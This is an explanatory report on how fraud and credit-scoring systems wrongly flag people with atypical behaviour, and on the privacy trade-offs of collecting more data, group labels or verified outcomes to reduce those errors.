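# The privacy cost of collecting data to reduce misclassification of minority behaviour

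## Why do automated checks wrongly flag people who behave unusually?

Banks, insurers, welfare agencies and online services use software to look for fraud, credit risk and misuse. An oversight system is any system that monitors people or their transactions for such a purpose. These systems learn what honest behaviour looks like from the people in their records, so they more often wrongly flag honest people who live differently from most people in those records. They may be members of an ethnic minority, migrants, disabled people or workers with irregular incomes. An atypical group is any set of people whose honest behaviour differs from what a system has learned to treat as normal.

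The usual way to reduce these errors is to learn more about people who behave unusually. A bank that knows why a customer sends a third of each month's wages abroad has less reason to freeze the account. But someone has to collect and keep that information, and an atypical group often has more to lose than other people if the information leaks or reaches a hostile official. In *Big Data, Data Science, and Civil Rights*, Barocas, Bradley and colleagues (2017) expected that organisations might be reluctant to collect more data, even to serve minority groups better, where this would appear to intrude on people's privacy. How much accuracy conflicts with privacy depends on why the errors arise. Some errors can be fixed with a few thousand extra records, some require one more fact about each person, and some can't be fixed at all.

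### Scores, thresholds and false positives

Most oversight systems score people. A model, which is a rule that a computer has fitted to past cases, calculates the score from recorded facts about a person, called features, such as monthly income, years at the current address or the hour of a payment. A higher score means that the person looks more like past cases of fraud or default. The system flags everyone who scores above a threshold that the operator sets, and the flag may lead to a refusal, an investigation or a frozen account.

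A false positive, or wrong flag, is an honest or eligible person whom the system flags. In the bank data behind *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (2022), by Pombal, Cruz and colleagues, it was a legitimate applicant whom the check blocked from opening an account. A creditworthy applicant whom a lender refuses is a false positive in the same sense, since the lender has marked as too risky somebody who would have repaid. (Credit researchers often count the other way round, with repayment as the "positive" outcome, and the same refusal then appears in their tables as a false negative.)

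The false positive rate of a group is the share of its honest members whom the system flags. The base rate is the share of the group who are fraudulent, or who would default. Base rates in fraud are low. In Pombal and colleagues' data, about 1% of more than 500,000 applications were fraudulent, so a check that approved every application would have been right about 99% of the time without catching any fraud. With so few fraudsters, even a small false positive rate can produce more wrong flags than right ones.

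### A worked example

In a hypothetical population of 100,000 people, 5,000 belong to an atypical group. In both groups 1% are fraudulent, which leaves 94,050 honest people in the majority and 4,950 in the atypical group. Honest people's scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on 0 in both groups, with a standard deviation (spread) of 1 in the majority and 1.5 in the atypical group. The system flags everyone who scores above 2.

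For the majority, the threshold is two standard deviations above the average, and 2.3% of honest people, about 2,140, score above it. For the atypical group, the same threshold is only 2 ÷ 1.5 = 1.33 standard deviations above the average, and 9.1% of honest people, about 451, score above it.

In this set-up, atypical people commit fraud at the same rate as the majority and have the same average score. Their scores vary more, and that alone makes their false positive rate four times as high. They are 5% of the honest population but 17% of the people wrongly flagged. A flag is also weaker evidence of fraud for them. Even if the system caught every fraudster, 90% of its flags in the atypical group would be wrong, compared with 69% in the majority.

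A stricter threshold does not solve this problem. Setting it at 3 reduces wrong flags to about 127 in the majority and 113 in the atypical group, a large improvement for both. But the atypical group's rate of wrong flags is now seventeen times the majority's, and more fraudsters go undetected in both groups.

### Where the extra error comes from

The example assumes the wider spread. In practice the spread has causes, and an overseer has to know which one applies before deciding what data to collect. The standard way to sort them comes from *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018), which divides each group's expected error into bias, variance and noise.

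Imagine drawing many training sets (collections of past cases) of the same size from one population and fitting a model to each. For any given person, take the majority vote of all these models. Bias, a technical term here and not a word for prejudice, is the error in that vote compared with the best prediction that anyone could make from the available features. Variance is the scatter of the single models around the vote. Noise is what remains, because even the best prediction sometimes fails when the features leave out things that matter. The gap in error between groups 0 and 1 is then

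gap = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|,

where N, B and V stand for each group's noise, bias and variance. The differences add up before anyone takes the absolute value, so a gap of zero may hide two faults that cancel. (For yes-or-no predictions the noise and variance terms also carry weights, since scatter around a wrong vote makes some predictions right.)

Chen and colleagues left out errors in the outcome records. These errors matter a great deal in oversight, because past investigators decided whom to look at. Including them gives four sources of unequal error, each of which requires a different kind of extra data to reduce.

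| Source of the gap | Data that could narrow it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too few records of the group (variance) | More records | Several thousand more past applications by recent migrants |
| One rule fitted to people who differ (bias) | A group label, which records who belongs to the group | A field marking the applicant as a recent migrant |
| Features that describe the group poorly (measurement noise) | More features per person | Rent payments, or a credit history from abroad |
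| Past investigations that targeted the group (distorted outcomes) | Independently checked outcomes | Investigations of cases drawn at random |

### Too few records

Even a perfectly representative dataset has few examples of minority behaviour, as Barocas and colleagues pointed out. In the worked example, a model's data would include nineteen majority people for every atypical one. The model's inferences about the atypical group would then depend heavily on which few of its members happened to be in the records.

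More records help with this. Chen and colleagues used census data on 32,561 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. When they enlarged the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the gap between men and women in false negatives (high earners whom the model took for low earners) shrank by 40%. But they extrapolated that even unlimited data of the same kind would leave a gap of about 4 percentage points in false negatives and 8 in false positives.

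A group's small size does not by itself bias a system consistently for or against it. Pombal and colleagues randomly split bank applicants into two invented groups that differed only in size, with the smaller making up 10% or 1% of the total. On average the models treated both groups alike, but when the sizes were very unequal, the results varied widely between splits, sometimes disadvantaging the small group and sometimes the large one.

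*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against collecting records in bulk. The study used seven public datasets covering credit, income, employment, crime and medical images. It removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data, then tested the models on people from both groups. It measured how much less often a model recognised a favourable outcome in the disadvantaged group. In credit, this is how much more often the model refused good borrowers from that group. In most datasets the gap hardly changed. In German credit data, where the disadvantaged group was applicants aged 25 or under, the gap was 7 points with all the young applicants included in training and 6 with none, though the margins of error were wide. The two clear exceptions were the census data, where the gap between men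 and women rose from 8 points to 21 once no women remained in the training set, and a set of chest X-rays, where the gap rose from 1 point to 6.

*The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) offers a plausible explanation. When two groups share one fitted rule, a record from either group improves the rule for both. If their features are distributed alike, the expected loss from limited data is the same for both groups, even when one supplied far fewer records. Equal numbers of records do not give the groups equal error when their features are distributed differently.

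Ceccon and colleagues ran no tests on fraud and did not study noisy or missing features. They urge readers not to treat the result as an excuse for neglecting inclusion. They advise using scarce, well-labelled data about disadvantaged groups for testing systems before using it for training. That seems right for oversight too, and it helps privacy because a test set can be much smaller than a training set.

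Rarity does more direct harm where a system has no recorded outcomes to learn from. Outlier detectors score people by how far they stand apart from everyone else, so being rare can be enough to get someone flagged. In *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024) simulated two groups of 1,000 with equal base rates, then deleted up to 80% of one group. One common detector, the isolation forest, scores people by how few random splits of the data it takes to separate them from the rest. It wrongly flagged members of the reduced group far more often. A detector that compares each person only with near neighbours wrongly flagged more of the larger group. In this simulation, the choice of detector determined which group was wrongly flagged more often, and an overseer can change the detector without collecting more data.

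### One rule for people who differ

When the same behaviour means different things in two groups, a single simple rule will fit the larger group and misclassify members of the smaller one, however many records there are. Haeri and Zweig (2020), in *The Crucial Role of Sensitive Attributes in Fair Classification*, constructed a hiring example in which capable women stand out by their university grades and capable men by their years of experience. Men are the majority, so a straight-line rule fitted to everybody rewards experience, and it classifies 97% of the men correctly but only 64% of the women. A model that uses each applicant's sex to apply a separate line to each group classifies everyone correctly.

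The data were constructed to split that cleanly, and real data seldom do. Chen and colleagues found in preliminary tests that fitting a separate model to each group raised the error for both, because each model was trained on fewer people. They also note that a large difference in bias points to a model that is too rigid. A more flexible model may find the second pattern without group labels, particularly if its data include proxies, which are recorded facts such as a surname or postcode that partly reveal a person's group. Deliberately using group labels to treat people equally is called fairness through awareness, and it has both defenders and opponents.

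Group labels also have to be accurate, and people may have reasons to misreport them. Ding and colleagues modelled members of a disadvantaged group who hide their membership for fear of disclosure or discrimination, and who alter related facts to match. This splits the group into small clusters that resemble neither population. As the share of people hiding their membership rose from 5% to 40%, the neighbour-based detector wrongly flagged more of the group. The other detectors also produced more false positives in this group than in the other. A system that frightens people into concealment can therefore raise their error rate.

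### Features that describe some people poorly

A credit file built from payslips, card payments and past loans contains a lot of information about a salaried employee but little about someone who works for cash, so the cash worker's score is partly guesswork. Error that arises because the recorded facts describe a person poorly is called measurement noise.

*Turning the Tables* (2022), which introduced a public set of bank-fraud data, gives the example of a feature that records the lighting at cash machines. If people aged 20 to 40 use machines in dark places more often, the feature will help to detect fraud in that age group but not in others. Pombal and colleagues tested the general case by adding two artificial features to their application data. The features distinguished fraudulent from honest applications well in one group and poorly in the other, while the fraud rate was the same in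 both. In the group with the poor features, the models flagged more honest people and missed more fraud. Hiding the group label from the models widened the gap in false positives.

Chen and colleagues proved that where noise differs between groups, a model can equalise their expected errors only by using additional information or by adding bias or variance, which makes its predictions worse than they could be. To decide what new data to collect, they suggest first finding the subgroups where the gap in errors is widest. In the census data, their model missed 41% of high-earning women in executive and managerial jobs but only 16% of the men. In all other occupations, it missed 54% of high-earning women and 46% of the men. The recorded features probably predicted managers' pay better for men, so a finer list of managerial jobs might help, without collecting more data from the other 88% of the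 sample.

Measurement noise can hurt one group more than another even when both groups have the same amount of it. In *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, Khani and Liang (2019) gave everyone the same amount of measurement error and assumed unlimited data. In their example, the quantity to predict averages 1 in the larger group and 4 in a group half its size, and the model receives only a noisy measurement of it. The best linear rule pulls each prediction toward the overall average, which is 2, so it predicts about 3.5 for a typical member of the smaller group, whose true value is 4. If the quantity were ability to repay, a lender would systematically underrate the smaller group. A group whose true average was lower than everyone else's would benefit from the same effect. On real data, noise widened the gap between groups that differed in average and spread, but left it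 unchanged in data on law students, where the groups were similar.

Collecting more features doesn't always help, because many surveillance rules count suspicious coincidences and each new feature adds another chance of one. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) gives the example of two neighbourhoods of 100,000 innocent people each, where a system flags anyone who matches a suspicious pattern on at least three of 100 attributes. In the lightly watched neighbourhood, each attribute has a 0.5% chance of matching by coincidence, and the system flags about 1,400 people (1.4%). In the heavily watched one, the chance is 2%, and it flags about 32,300 (32%). By the same formula, monitoring 200 attributes with the same threshold would raise the rates to about 8% and 76%.

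Whether a new feature reduces wrongful flags therefore depends on whether it explains the behaviour that looked odd. In the worked example, if the atypical group's extra spread were all measurement noise, features good enough to remove it would lower the group's wrongful flag rate from 9.1% to the majority's 2.3%. A feature that only records more oddities would raise the rate.

### Distorted records of past outcomes

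A model learns to recognise fraud from cases that people have labelled as fraud, and people label only the cases they check. Two districts might each have a fraud rate of 5%. If inspectors check 400 claims in the first and 100 in the second, they will find about 20 frauds in the first and 5 in the second. The records then show four times as much fraud in the first district. If the agency divides next year's 500 checks in proportion to the recorded frauds, the first district gets 400 again, and nobody notices that the true rates are equal. The risk of this is greatest where an agency has long singled out one group, as in the Dutch childcare-benefit scandal.

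*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, 2017) proves in a mathematical model that a feedback loop can keep sending police back to the same neighbourhoods, whatever the true crime rate. Crimes that residents report weaken the loop but do not remove it. Similarly, when an account-opening check leads a bank to block an applicant as a fraudster, the bank never learns whether the applicant was honest, and the blocked application may enter the next training set as fraud.

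False labels in the training data can seriously harm a group. Pombal and colleagues relabelled honest applications from one group as fraud until the group looked twice as fraudulent as it was, and the trained models then wrongly flagged more of its members. Ceccon and colleagues changed 20% of the disadvantaged group's favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones. In the census data, this widened the gap between men and women from 8 points to 21, as much as removing every woman from the training set did. The harm was greatest in datasets with strong proxies for the group, which let a model link the false labels to the group's members without seeing a group label. With the false labels in place, leaving the group out of training gave a slightly smaller gap than keeping it in for six of eight comparisons, though most of the differences were within the margin of error. Collecting extra records from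 a distorted source can therefore reduce people's privacy and make the errors worse.

Outcome data that do not depend on earlier suspicion could correct this. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulated an insurer that investigates only the claims with the highest scores, which is common practice. The insurer could go on investigating and still never learn the true fraud rates. When it chose claims partly at random, its estimates converged on the true rates. But random checks require somebody to open the files of people whom nobody suspects. *Hidden Tails* (2026), on measuring risks that selective records conceal, warns that targeted collection of outcomes can burden particular groups disproportionately and expose sensitive financial or health information.

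### Errors that no added data removes

Sometimes base rates really do differ between groups, and then a gap in error follows from arithmetic. Pombal and colleagues use an identity from the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, which for any one group reads

FPR = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose that in two groups half of all flags are correct and the system catches 60% of fraudsters. If the base rate of fraud is 1% in the first group and 2% in the second, the system must wrongly flag about 0.6% of honest people in the first group and 1.2% in the second. An overseer can equalise these false positive rates only if the share of correct flags or the share of fraudsters caught differs between the groups. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) lists a family of such results, all showing that common standards of fairness conflict when base rates differ.

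Better data still reduces the harm. If more features raised the share of correct flags from 50% to 90%, the false positive rates in this example would fall to about 0.07% and 0.14%. Far fewer honest people would be flagged, but those in the second group would still be twice as likely to be flagged as those in the first.

A group's higher base rate may not reflect anything its members did. The bank data in *Turning the Tables* contain more fraud among older applicants, perhaps because fraudsters prefer to impersonate older people, who get larger lines of credit from banks. Honest older applicants then face more wrong flags because of other people's crimes. Recorded base rates may also result from feedback loops in which past records send inspectors back to the same people. Ceccon and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to tell a distortion from a real difference between groups using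 a dataset alone. An agency needs outcomes from cases it did not select on suspicion before it treats a recorded difference as a fact about a group.

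## Can a system be fair to a group it is not allowed to see?

Many organisations try to avoid discrimination by leaving group labels out of their data, which computer scientists call fairness through blindness. This seems to help privacy too, since nobody can leak or misuse labels that were never collected. But it can reduce accuracy where the same behaviour means different things in different groups.

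Withholding group labels from a system also hides less than it appears to. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) noted in *Fairness Through Awareness* that months or years of online activity can reveal people's group even if no single field records it. For instance, deleting the sex and sexual preference fields from a gay man's Facebook profile would almost certainly not hide that he is gay, because his friends' profiles give a strong clue. Lenders can use such proxies to discriminate deliberately, and may also discriminate through them without noticing.

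### Similar people, similar outcomes

Dwork and colleagues proposed instead that a system should treat two people similarly if they are similar for the task at hand. Two applicants who are equally likely to repay are similar for lending, whatever else differs between them. The formal condition is

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of people x and y.

The similarity measure, d, gives the distance between two people for this task, from 0 (no relevant difference) to 1 (completely different). M is the decision system. It may use chance, so Mx is a list of probabilities, one for each outcome that person x might get, such as a 3% chance of a flag and a 97% chance of no flag. D is the distance between two such lists. In the simplest version it is half the sum of the differences between the probabilities, and where the only outcomes are "flag" and "no flag", that equals the difference between the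 two people's chances of a flag. If d(x, y) is 0.05 and x has a 3% chance of a flag, y's chance can be at most 8%. (Another version of D compares ratios of probabilities, which makes the condition a generalisation of differential privacy.)

An ordinary threshold breaks this rule because it always flags someone just above it and never flags someone just below it, although the two are almost identical. To comply, an operator would have to let the chance of a flag rise gradually with the score.

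A system that flagged everybody with the same probability would comply perfectly and be useless. Dwork and colleagues therefore add a loss L(x, a), the cost to the operator of giving person x the outcome a, and look for the cheapest system that still complies:

minimise the average over all x of Σₐ Mx(a) · L(x, a), subject to D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair.

Mx(a) is the probability that x gets outcome a. The loss and the limits are linear in these probabilities, so this is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. But solving it requires a value of d for every pair of people, and 100,000 people form about five billion pairs.

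The protection is only as good as d, because the condition allows any difference in treatment that d allows. In one of the paper's examples, d separates people by something like a credit score, and nine-tenths of a minority but one-tenth of the majority fall into the low-credit cluster. The lender must treat everyone in that cluster alike, but it may show them all a worse offer, or even a hostile advertisement that drives away most of the minority and few others. Dwork and colleagues proved that the condition guarantees two groups similar treatment on average only if the groups lie close together under d. If d relies on features that describe an atypical group poorly, its honest members will look different from other honest people, and the condition will allow the system to flag them wrongly.

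### Knowing the group and knowing the facts

The paper argues against blindness with a hypothetical example in which a minority's culture steers its most talented students toward science and engineering and its less talented ones toward finance, while the majority does the reverse. An organisation that wants talent, but knows only the majority's habits, selects people with a background in economics, and so gets the majority's best students and the minority's weaker ones. It may select from both groups in exact proportion to their size, so a check on selection rates would not reveal the problem.

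This invented example proves that a rule that ignores groups can systematically pick the wrong people. The organisation does not necessarily have to know who belongs to the minority, though, since a good test of ability would find the talented students in both groups without any label. Because the example is invented, we also can't use it to estimate how often a feature reverses its meaning between real groups.

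The awareness in the paper's title means knowing how similar people are for the task, which may or may not require group labels.

Group labels and task-relevant facts also affect privacy differently. A label is a single field, but it rarely changes, it exposes the person to anyone hostile to the group, and a system that relies on it must collect it from everybody, including people it would never have flagged. Facts such as the reason for a transfer abroad are more numerous and often more intimate. But an overseer can limit requests for them to doubtful cases, and they can settle an individual case, whereas a label only shifts the odds for the whole group. The two kinds of data overlap, since a monthly transfer to a brother in Manila is a relevant fact and also a strong proxy for the group label.

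### Where the similarity measure comes from

Dwork and colleagues called justifying the availability of the distance measure d "one of the most challenging aspects" of their framework. They thought a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it, and they wanted it to be public and open to revision. Lenders already use a crude one-dimensional version, the credit score. Machine learning can estimate distances between members of the same group, but comparisons across groups may take human insight, such as knowing that a minority's engineers correspond to the majority's financiers. One suggestion is to build the measure for the majority first, then match each minority member to the majority members they most resemble. This requires knowing who belongs to which group, so the people who build d need that private information instead of the decision-maker.

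Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, showed how to manage with much less information. Experts judge the distance for only a small random sample of pairs, and their answers may contain errors. In return, the guarantee covers sets of pairs instead of every individual pair. One set might contain every pairing of a recent migrant with a long-term resident in the same occupation. For each set S on a chosen list C, the system must satisfy

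average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over S ≤ average of d(x, x′) over S + τ,

where f is the score and τ a small tolerance. If the people paired in a set are nearly identical on average, most of the individual pairs get close to full protection as well.

The number of expert judgements needed grows roughly in proportion to log|C| ÷ (γτ²), where |C| is the number of sets on the list and γ is the smallest share of sampled pairs that any of them contains. A list of a million sets takes only about twice as many judgements as a list of a thousand, but if the smallest set is ten times rarer, the list takes ten times as many. A regulator can offset this by sampling small groups more heavily. Kim and colleagues also proved that the number of judgements cannot be cut much below log|C| unless the scores become nearly useless. Their results are theoretical, and they did not test them on real decisions.

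Experts may find it hard to put a number on the difference between two people. In *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026) instead ask them which of two people is more similar to a third. The method assumes that the difference between people is a weighted distance between their recorded features, and that experts sometimes answer wrongly, more often when the two distances are close. It then finds the weights that best explain the answers. In their simulations, the estimates approached the true measure. But a distance between recorded features cannot reflect a fact that nobody recorded, so this method does little for people whose records leave out whatever makes their behaviour reasonable.

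Human judges may not settle what belongs in d either. Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (*Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, 2025) showed 234 online participants 14 pairs of real defendants from Maryland with similar criminal records, where a model had rated one defendant low-risk and the other high-risk, and asked whether the difference was fair. Some participants also saw the defendants' race, some their sex and some their age. If seeing one of these facts made more people accept the difference, that would suggest it made similar people look dissimilar. The share who called the difference fair was 54% without these facts, 56% with race, 54% with sex and 58% with age, and none of the gaps was statistically significant. The researchers still concluded that the measure should include age and sex and ignore race, relying partly on participants' written reasons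 and on legal arguments. Their conclusion is a policy choice, and a panel drawn only from the majority may know no more about a minority than the organisation that selected economists.

### Using the label in training and hiding it afterwards

One apparent compromise is to use the group label while building a system and withhold it when the system makes decisions. The operator then needs labels for people in the training data but not for every new applicant. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) tested such methods.

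In one simulation, an employer had always hired on experience alone. Women averaged 5 years of experience and men 11, so the employer hired women at about a quarter of the men's rate. Researchers then trained a model to equalise hiring rates without using anyone's sex at decision time. The data included hair length, and the model favoured applicants with long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years' experience, accepted long-haired men with less experience, and matched the employer's past decisions 74% of the time instead of 96%.

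A less artificial test used about 9,000 applications to a master's programme, with half held back for testing. To imitate past prejudice, the researchers changed a quarter of the admitted women's records to rejections. The corrected model turned 43 admissions into rejections, including five for women whose other features resembled men's. On public records of credit-card default, the method reduced accuracy from 82% to 74% and slightly widened the gap between men and women. The researchers attributed such failures to approximations in that particular method.

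Lipton and colleagues proved that the most accurate way to reach equal selection rates, or equal false positive rates, is to rank people within each group and set a separate threshold for each group. In the earlier worked example, raising the threshold from 2 to 3 for the atypical group alone would cut that group's wrong flags by three-quarters without changing anything for the majority. But the system would need to know everyone's group label at decision time. It would also miss more fraud in the atypical group, and fraudsters would have a reason to claim they belong to it.

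The proof assumes that the operator knows the true probabilities, which are hard to estimate for a group with few records, but it still shows the conflict with privacy. If the other features reveal the group perfectly, a system without the label can infer it and do everything a system with the label could, so hiding the label protects nobody. If they reveal it only partly, the correction goes to people who resemble the group, and members who don't resemble it may be worse off.

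### Should a group gain from the data it gives?

Even a system that uses labels openly may harm the people who supply them. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, compared a generic model, which never sees group labels, with a personalised one that does. They proposed two conditions:

- Each group's predictions should be at least as accurate with its label as they would be under the generic model.
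- No group should get more accurate predictions by reporting a different group's label.

An operator can check both by training one extra model. On data about 1,152 people screened for sleep apnoea, adding age and sex reduced the overall error from 20.4% to 19.4%. The error fell by 11.3 percentage points for women under 30, but rose by 2.8 points for men under 30 and by 2.6 for women over 60. The groups were small, and the increase for young men amounts to one or two people out of 49, though similar effects appeared on test data. With a standard type of model, at least one group significantly failed the test in four of six clinical datasets. In a model that predicted deaths among patients with kidney injury, adding sex and race reduced the overall error by 1.4 points but increased it by 2.7 points for Black men.

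The harm can come from a model that is too simple. Suppose young men and old women have a disease, while young women and old men do not. A model that adds a fixed amount to the score for being young and another for being female will give young women the highest scores. In the paper's invented data, this model made 24 errors, compared with the generic model's 50, but all 24 were on young women, for whom the generic model had made none. More flexible models corrected some cases but created new failures in others. The reliable fix is to use the generic model's predictions for the harmed group. The paper advises against asking for sensitive data without a demonstrable gain.

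The test assumes that people want accurate predictions, but a fraudster does not, so it needs adjusting for oversight. The relevant gain is a lower false positive rate among a group's honest members. By that measure, the first condition still makes sense, but the second can fail for a harmless reason. With thresholds of 2 and 3, honest people in the majority could reduce their false positive rate from 2.3% to about 0.1% by pretending to be atypical.

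Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues later proved in *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction* (2022) that with 19 or more yes-or-no attributes, nobody could reliably check that every group benefits from personalization, even with data on all 8 billion people alive. Their rule of thumb is that each group should contain more people than there are groups, but 19 such attributes divide humanity into 524,288 groups of about 15,000 people each.

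The limits are tight for short lists of attributes too. Under a formula from Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025), *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, detecting a one-point gain in accuracy from one yes-or-no attribute takes at least 11,000 people per group if the test is to be wrong less than a quarter of the time in the worst case. A five-point gain takes at least 440. When they added age and race to a model that predicted long hospital stays, predictions for younger non-white patients appeared to get 2.2 points worse, but no test on the 13,337 patients could reliably establish whether the extra data helped or harmed. They also proved that adding an attribute can leave accuracy unchanged but make a model's explanations worse, which matters to anyone trying to contest a flag.

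A small group can supply evidence of a large gain in accuracy but not of a small one, so a strict burden of proof would block many questions about the smallest groups, who may need them most. Relaxing the standard would let operators collect sensitive data for a gain that might be due to chance. The sensible course for oversight is to allow few questions, and only those that could plausibly bring a large gain. *Participatory Personalization in Classification* (2023) also proposes letting people decide whether to answer, showing them the expected gain and dropping questions that bring none. It warns against guessing the group label of someone who declines, because that person may then get worse predictions than the generic model would give.

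### Keeping the data from the decision-maker

Dwork and colleagues also separated the party that holds the data from the party that uses the decisions. Their example was an advertising network that tracked people online and sorted them into 66 groups, which Capital One used to choose which credit card to show each visitor. In their scheme, the network is a trusted data owner that holds the personal details and assigns each person to a category at random, within the fairness limits set by the similarity measure d. The card company states its preferences through the loss function and receives only the categories. However it uses them, it cannot treat two people more differently than d allows, provided that it uses no other information about them.

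A bank could work the same way. An independent body would hold customers' explanations and return only a decision to flag or clear, so the bank would never see why a customer sends money abroad. But the independent body would hold a lot of sensitive data, and in the original example the trusted party was a company that tracked people across the web.

Categories can also leak private information, even if the owner gives HIV-positive people the same mix of categories as everyone else. The owner could still place everyone with AIDS in one category, along with a matching share of HIV-negative people. An advertiser that refused business from that category would exclude everyone with AIDS and lose few other customers. Dwork and colleagues left open whether a suitable d would prevent this.

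Kim and colleagues' method works with a less powerful data owner. A regulator could see sensitive facts about the sampled pairs while the system's developer saw none. The regulator could then adjust the finished system's scores without access to its training data. The guarantee covers only the people whose scores are adjusted, so the regulator would have to repeat the process for new applicants.

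## Does more detail about each borrower reduce wrong refusals of credit?

Lenders refuse some people who would have repaid, and they make this mistake more often when they know little about the applicant. If the cause is measurement noise, more detail about each applicant should reduce these mistakes. Researchers can test this in American consumer credit, because a few companies hold records on nearly every adult and the same people can be followed for years to see who repaid.

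### Thin files

Three nationwide companies, called credit bureaus, collect reports from lenders on who has borrowed, how much they owe and whether they pay on time. These reports make up a person's credit file. Scoring firms use the file to calculate a credit score, based mainly on the number of accounts, the age of the file, past defaults, the balances owed and the mix of loan types. Income, savings and everyday spending are mostly left out.

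Equifax, a credit bureau, calls a credit file thin if it contains two accounts or fewer, and estimated in 2022 that 62 million Americans had thin files, as Zhao and Cochran (2025) report in *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*. Young people have had little time to open accounts, and a migrant's American file usually starts empty, even if they repaid many loans in their home country. Zhao and Cochran report that scoring problems of this kind more often affect low-income households and Black and Hispanic consumers.

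In 2015 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer lending, estimated that 25.9 million adults, or 11%, had no credit file in December 2010. The CFPB (2025) later revised this widely circulated figure to 13.5 million, or 5.8%, and estimated that 7.0 million adults, or 2.7%, had no file in December 2020.

The CFPB's original estimate of the number of adults with no credit record was too high because its sample left out files that contained only deferred student loans, closed accounts or debts in collection. Most of the people removed from that count were reclassified as having a file too old or too sparse to score. In 2020 that category held 9.8% of adults, about 25 million people. The credit bureaus already hold data on them, sometimes including an unpaid debt, but they still have no score. The CFPB has not yet published corrected figures by age or ethnicity.

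### How much less precise are the scores?

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured how well credit scores work for different groups of mortgage applicants. They linked the anonymised files of 50 million people from the credit bureau TransUnion, covering 2009 to 2017, to property records, data on mortgage lenders and a marketing company's address histories. The bureau also supplied estimated incomes, and the researchers inferred who belonged to an ethnic minority from names and addresses.

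Refused applicants have no mortgage to default on, so Blattner and Nelson checked whether each applicant, approved or refused, fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan in the next two years. More than 90% of applicants had at least one of these other forms of credit.

The measure of precision was the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen person who did not default as safer than a randomly chosen person who did. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

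The gap between groups could come from the scoring model or from the applicants' files. To test whether the model was the cause, the researchers built their own using about 365,000 applicants, with up to 219 facts about each. They trained a separate model for each group, then tried giving the groups equal weight in training. Neither change noticeably narrowed the gap, which suggests that the same facts predict default in much the same way for each group.

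Differences in the amount of credit history, past defaults and the mix of loans accounted for about half of the gap in precision between minority and other applicants. The AUC for predicting default was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two. They were also about twice as likely to have a serious past default, which makes later defaults harder to predict.

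The other half was concentrated among people who had never defaulted. Blattner and Nelson suspected that some of them had borrowed from payday lenders, who make short-term, high-cost loans and often don't report to the main bureaus. They added payday-loan records from a specialist bureau, and the gap stayed the same. In this case, adding very revealing data about poor borrowers did not improve fairness. The remaining gap may arise because minority and low-income workers have less stable earnings. If so, a longer record of the past would do little to predict who will lose a job next year.

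### What equal precision would change

The harm from an imprecise score comes from how a sensible lender uses it. Blattner and Nelson model the score s as the applicant's true creditworthiness plus random noise. The lender knows how noisy the scores are in each group and discounts them accordingly. If the score is the only information, its best estimate for an applicant is

x = w·s + (1 − w)·μ, with w = h ÷ (h + h₀),

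where μ is the average creditworthiness of the applicant's group, h is the precision of the score (1 divided by the variance of its noise) and h₀ is 1 divided by the variance of creditworthiness within the group. A noisy score has a small w, so the lender's estimate stays close to the group average whatever the applicant has done.

Suppose that creditworthiness averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and that the lender approves anyone whose estimate is at least 1. An applicant whose true value is 1.5 deserves a loan. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the applicant needs a score of 1.25 and gets one 69% of the time. If the noise is 2.2 times as large, the applicant needs a score of 2.21 and gets one only 26% of the time. (Where a lender approves most of a group, noise works the other way and carries risky applicants over the limit.)

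The ratio of 2.2 is Blattner and Nelson's estimate for minority applicants compared with others. To reach it, they needed to know how risky the last few people approved in each group were. They used the Community Reinvestment Act, under which regulators periodically examine whether banks lend enough in poorer areas. Banks lend more freely in the months before an exam. If a bank makes ten extra loans and three extra borrowers default, the default rate among its borderline borrowers is 30%. In the data, this rate was 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for others. The small difference gives no sign that banks required minority applicants to be less risky than others.

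Giving minority applicants scores as precise as everyone else's, with nothing else changed in the model, raised their approval rate by 8 percentage points from about 35%. This closed about half of the gap with other applicants. Nearly half of the rise came from fewer refusals of people who met the lender's standard. The approval rate for low-income applicants rose by only 0.8 points, partly because better scores also identified risky people whom lenders had been approving.

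These estimates assume perfectly equal information, which no known dataset provides, so they suggest roughly the most that better data could do. They cover only refinancing loans in a simplified competitive market, and those for low-income applicants are less certain because the exams affected lending to them less clearly. Even with equal information, half of the approval gap would remain, because the groups also differ in their underlying risk of default.

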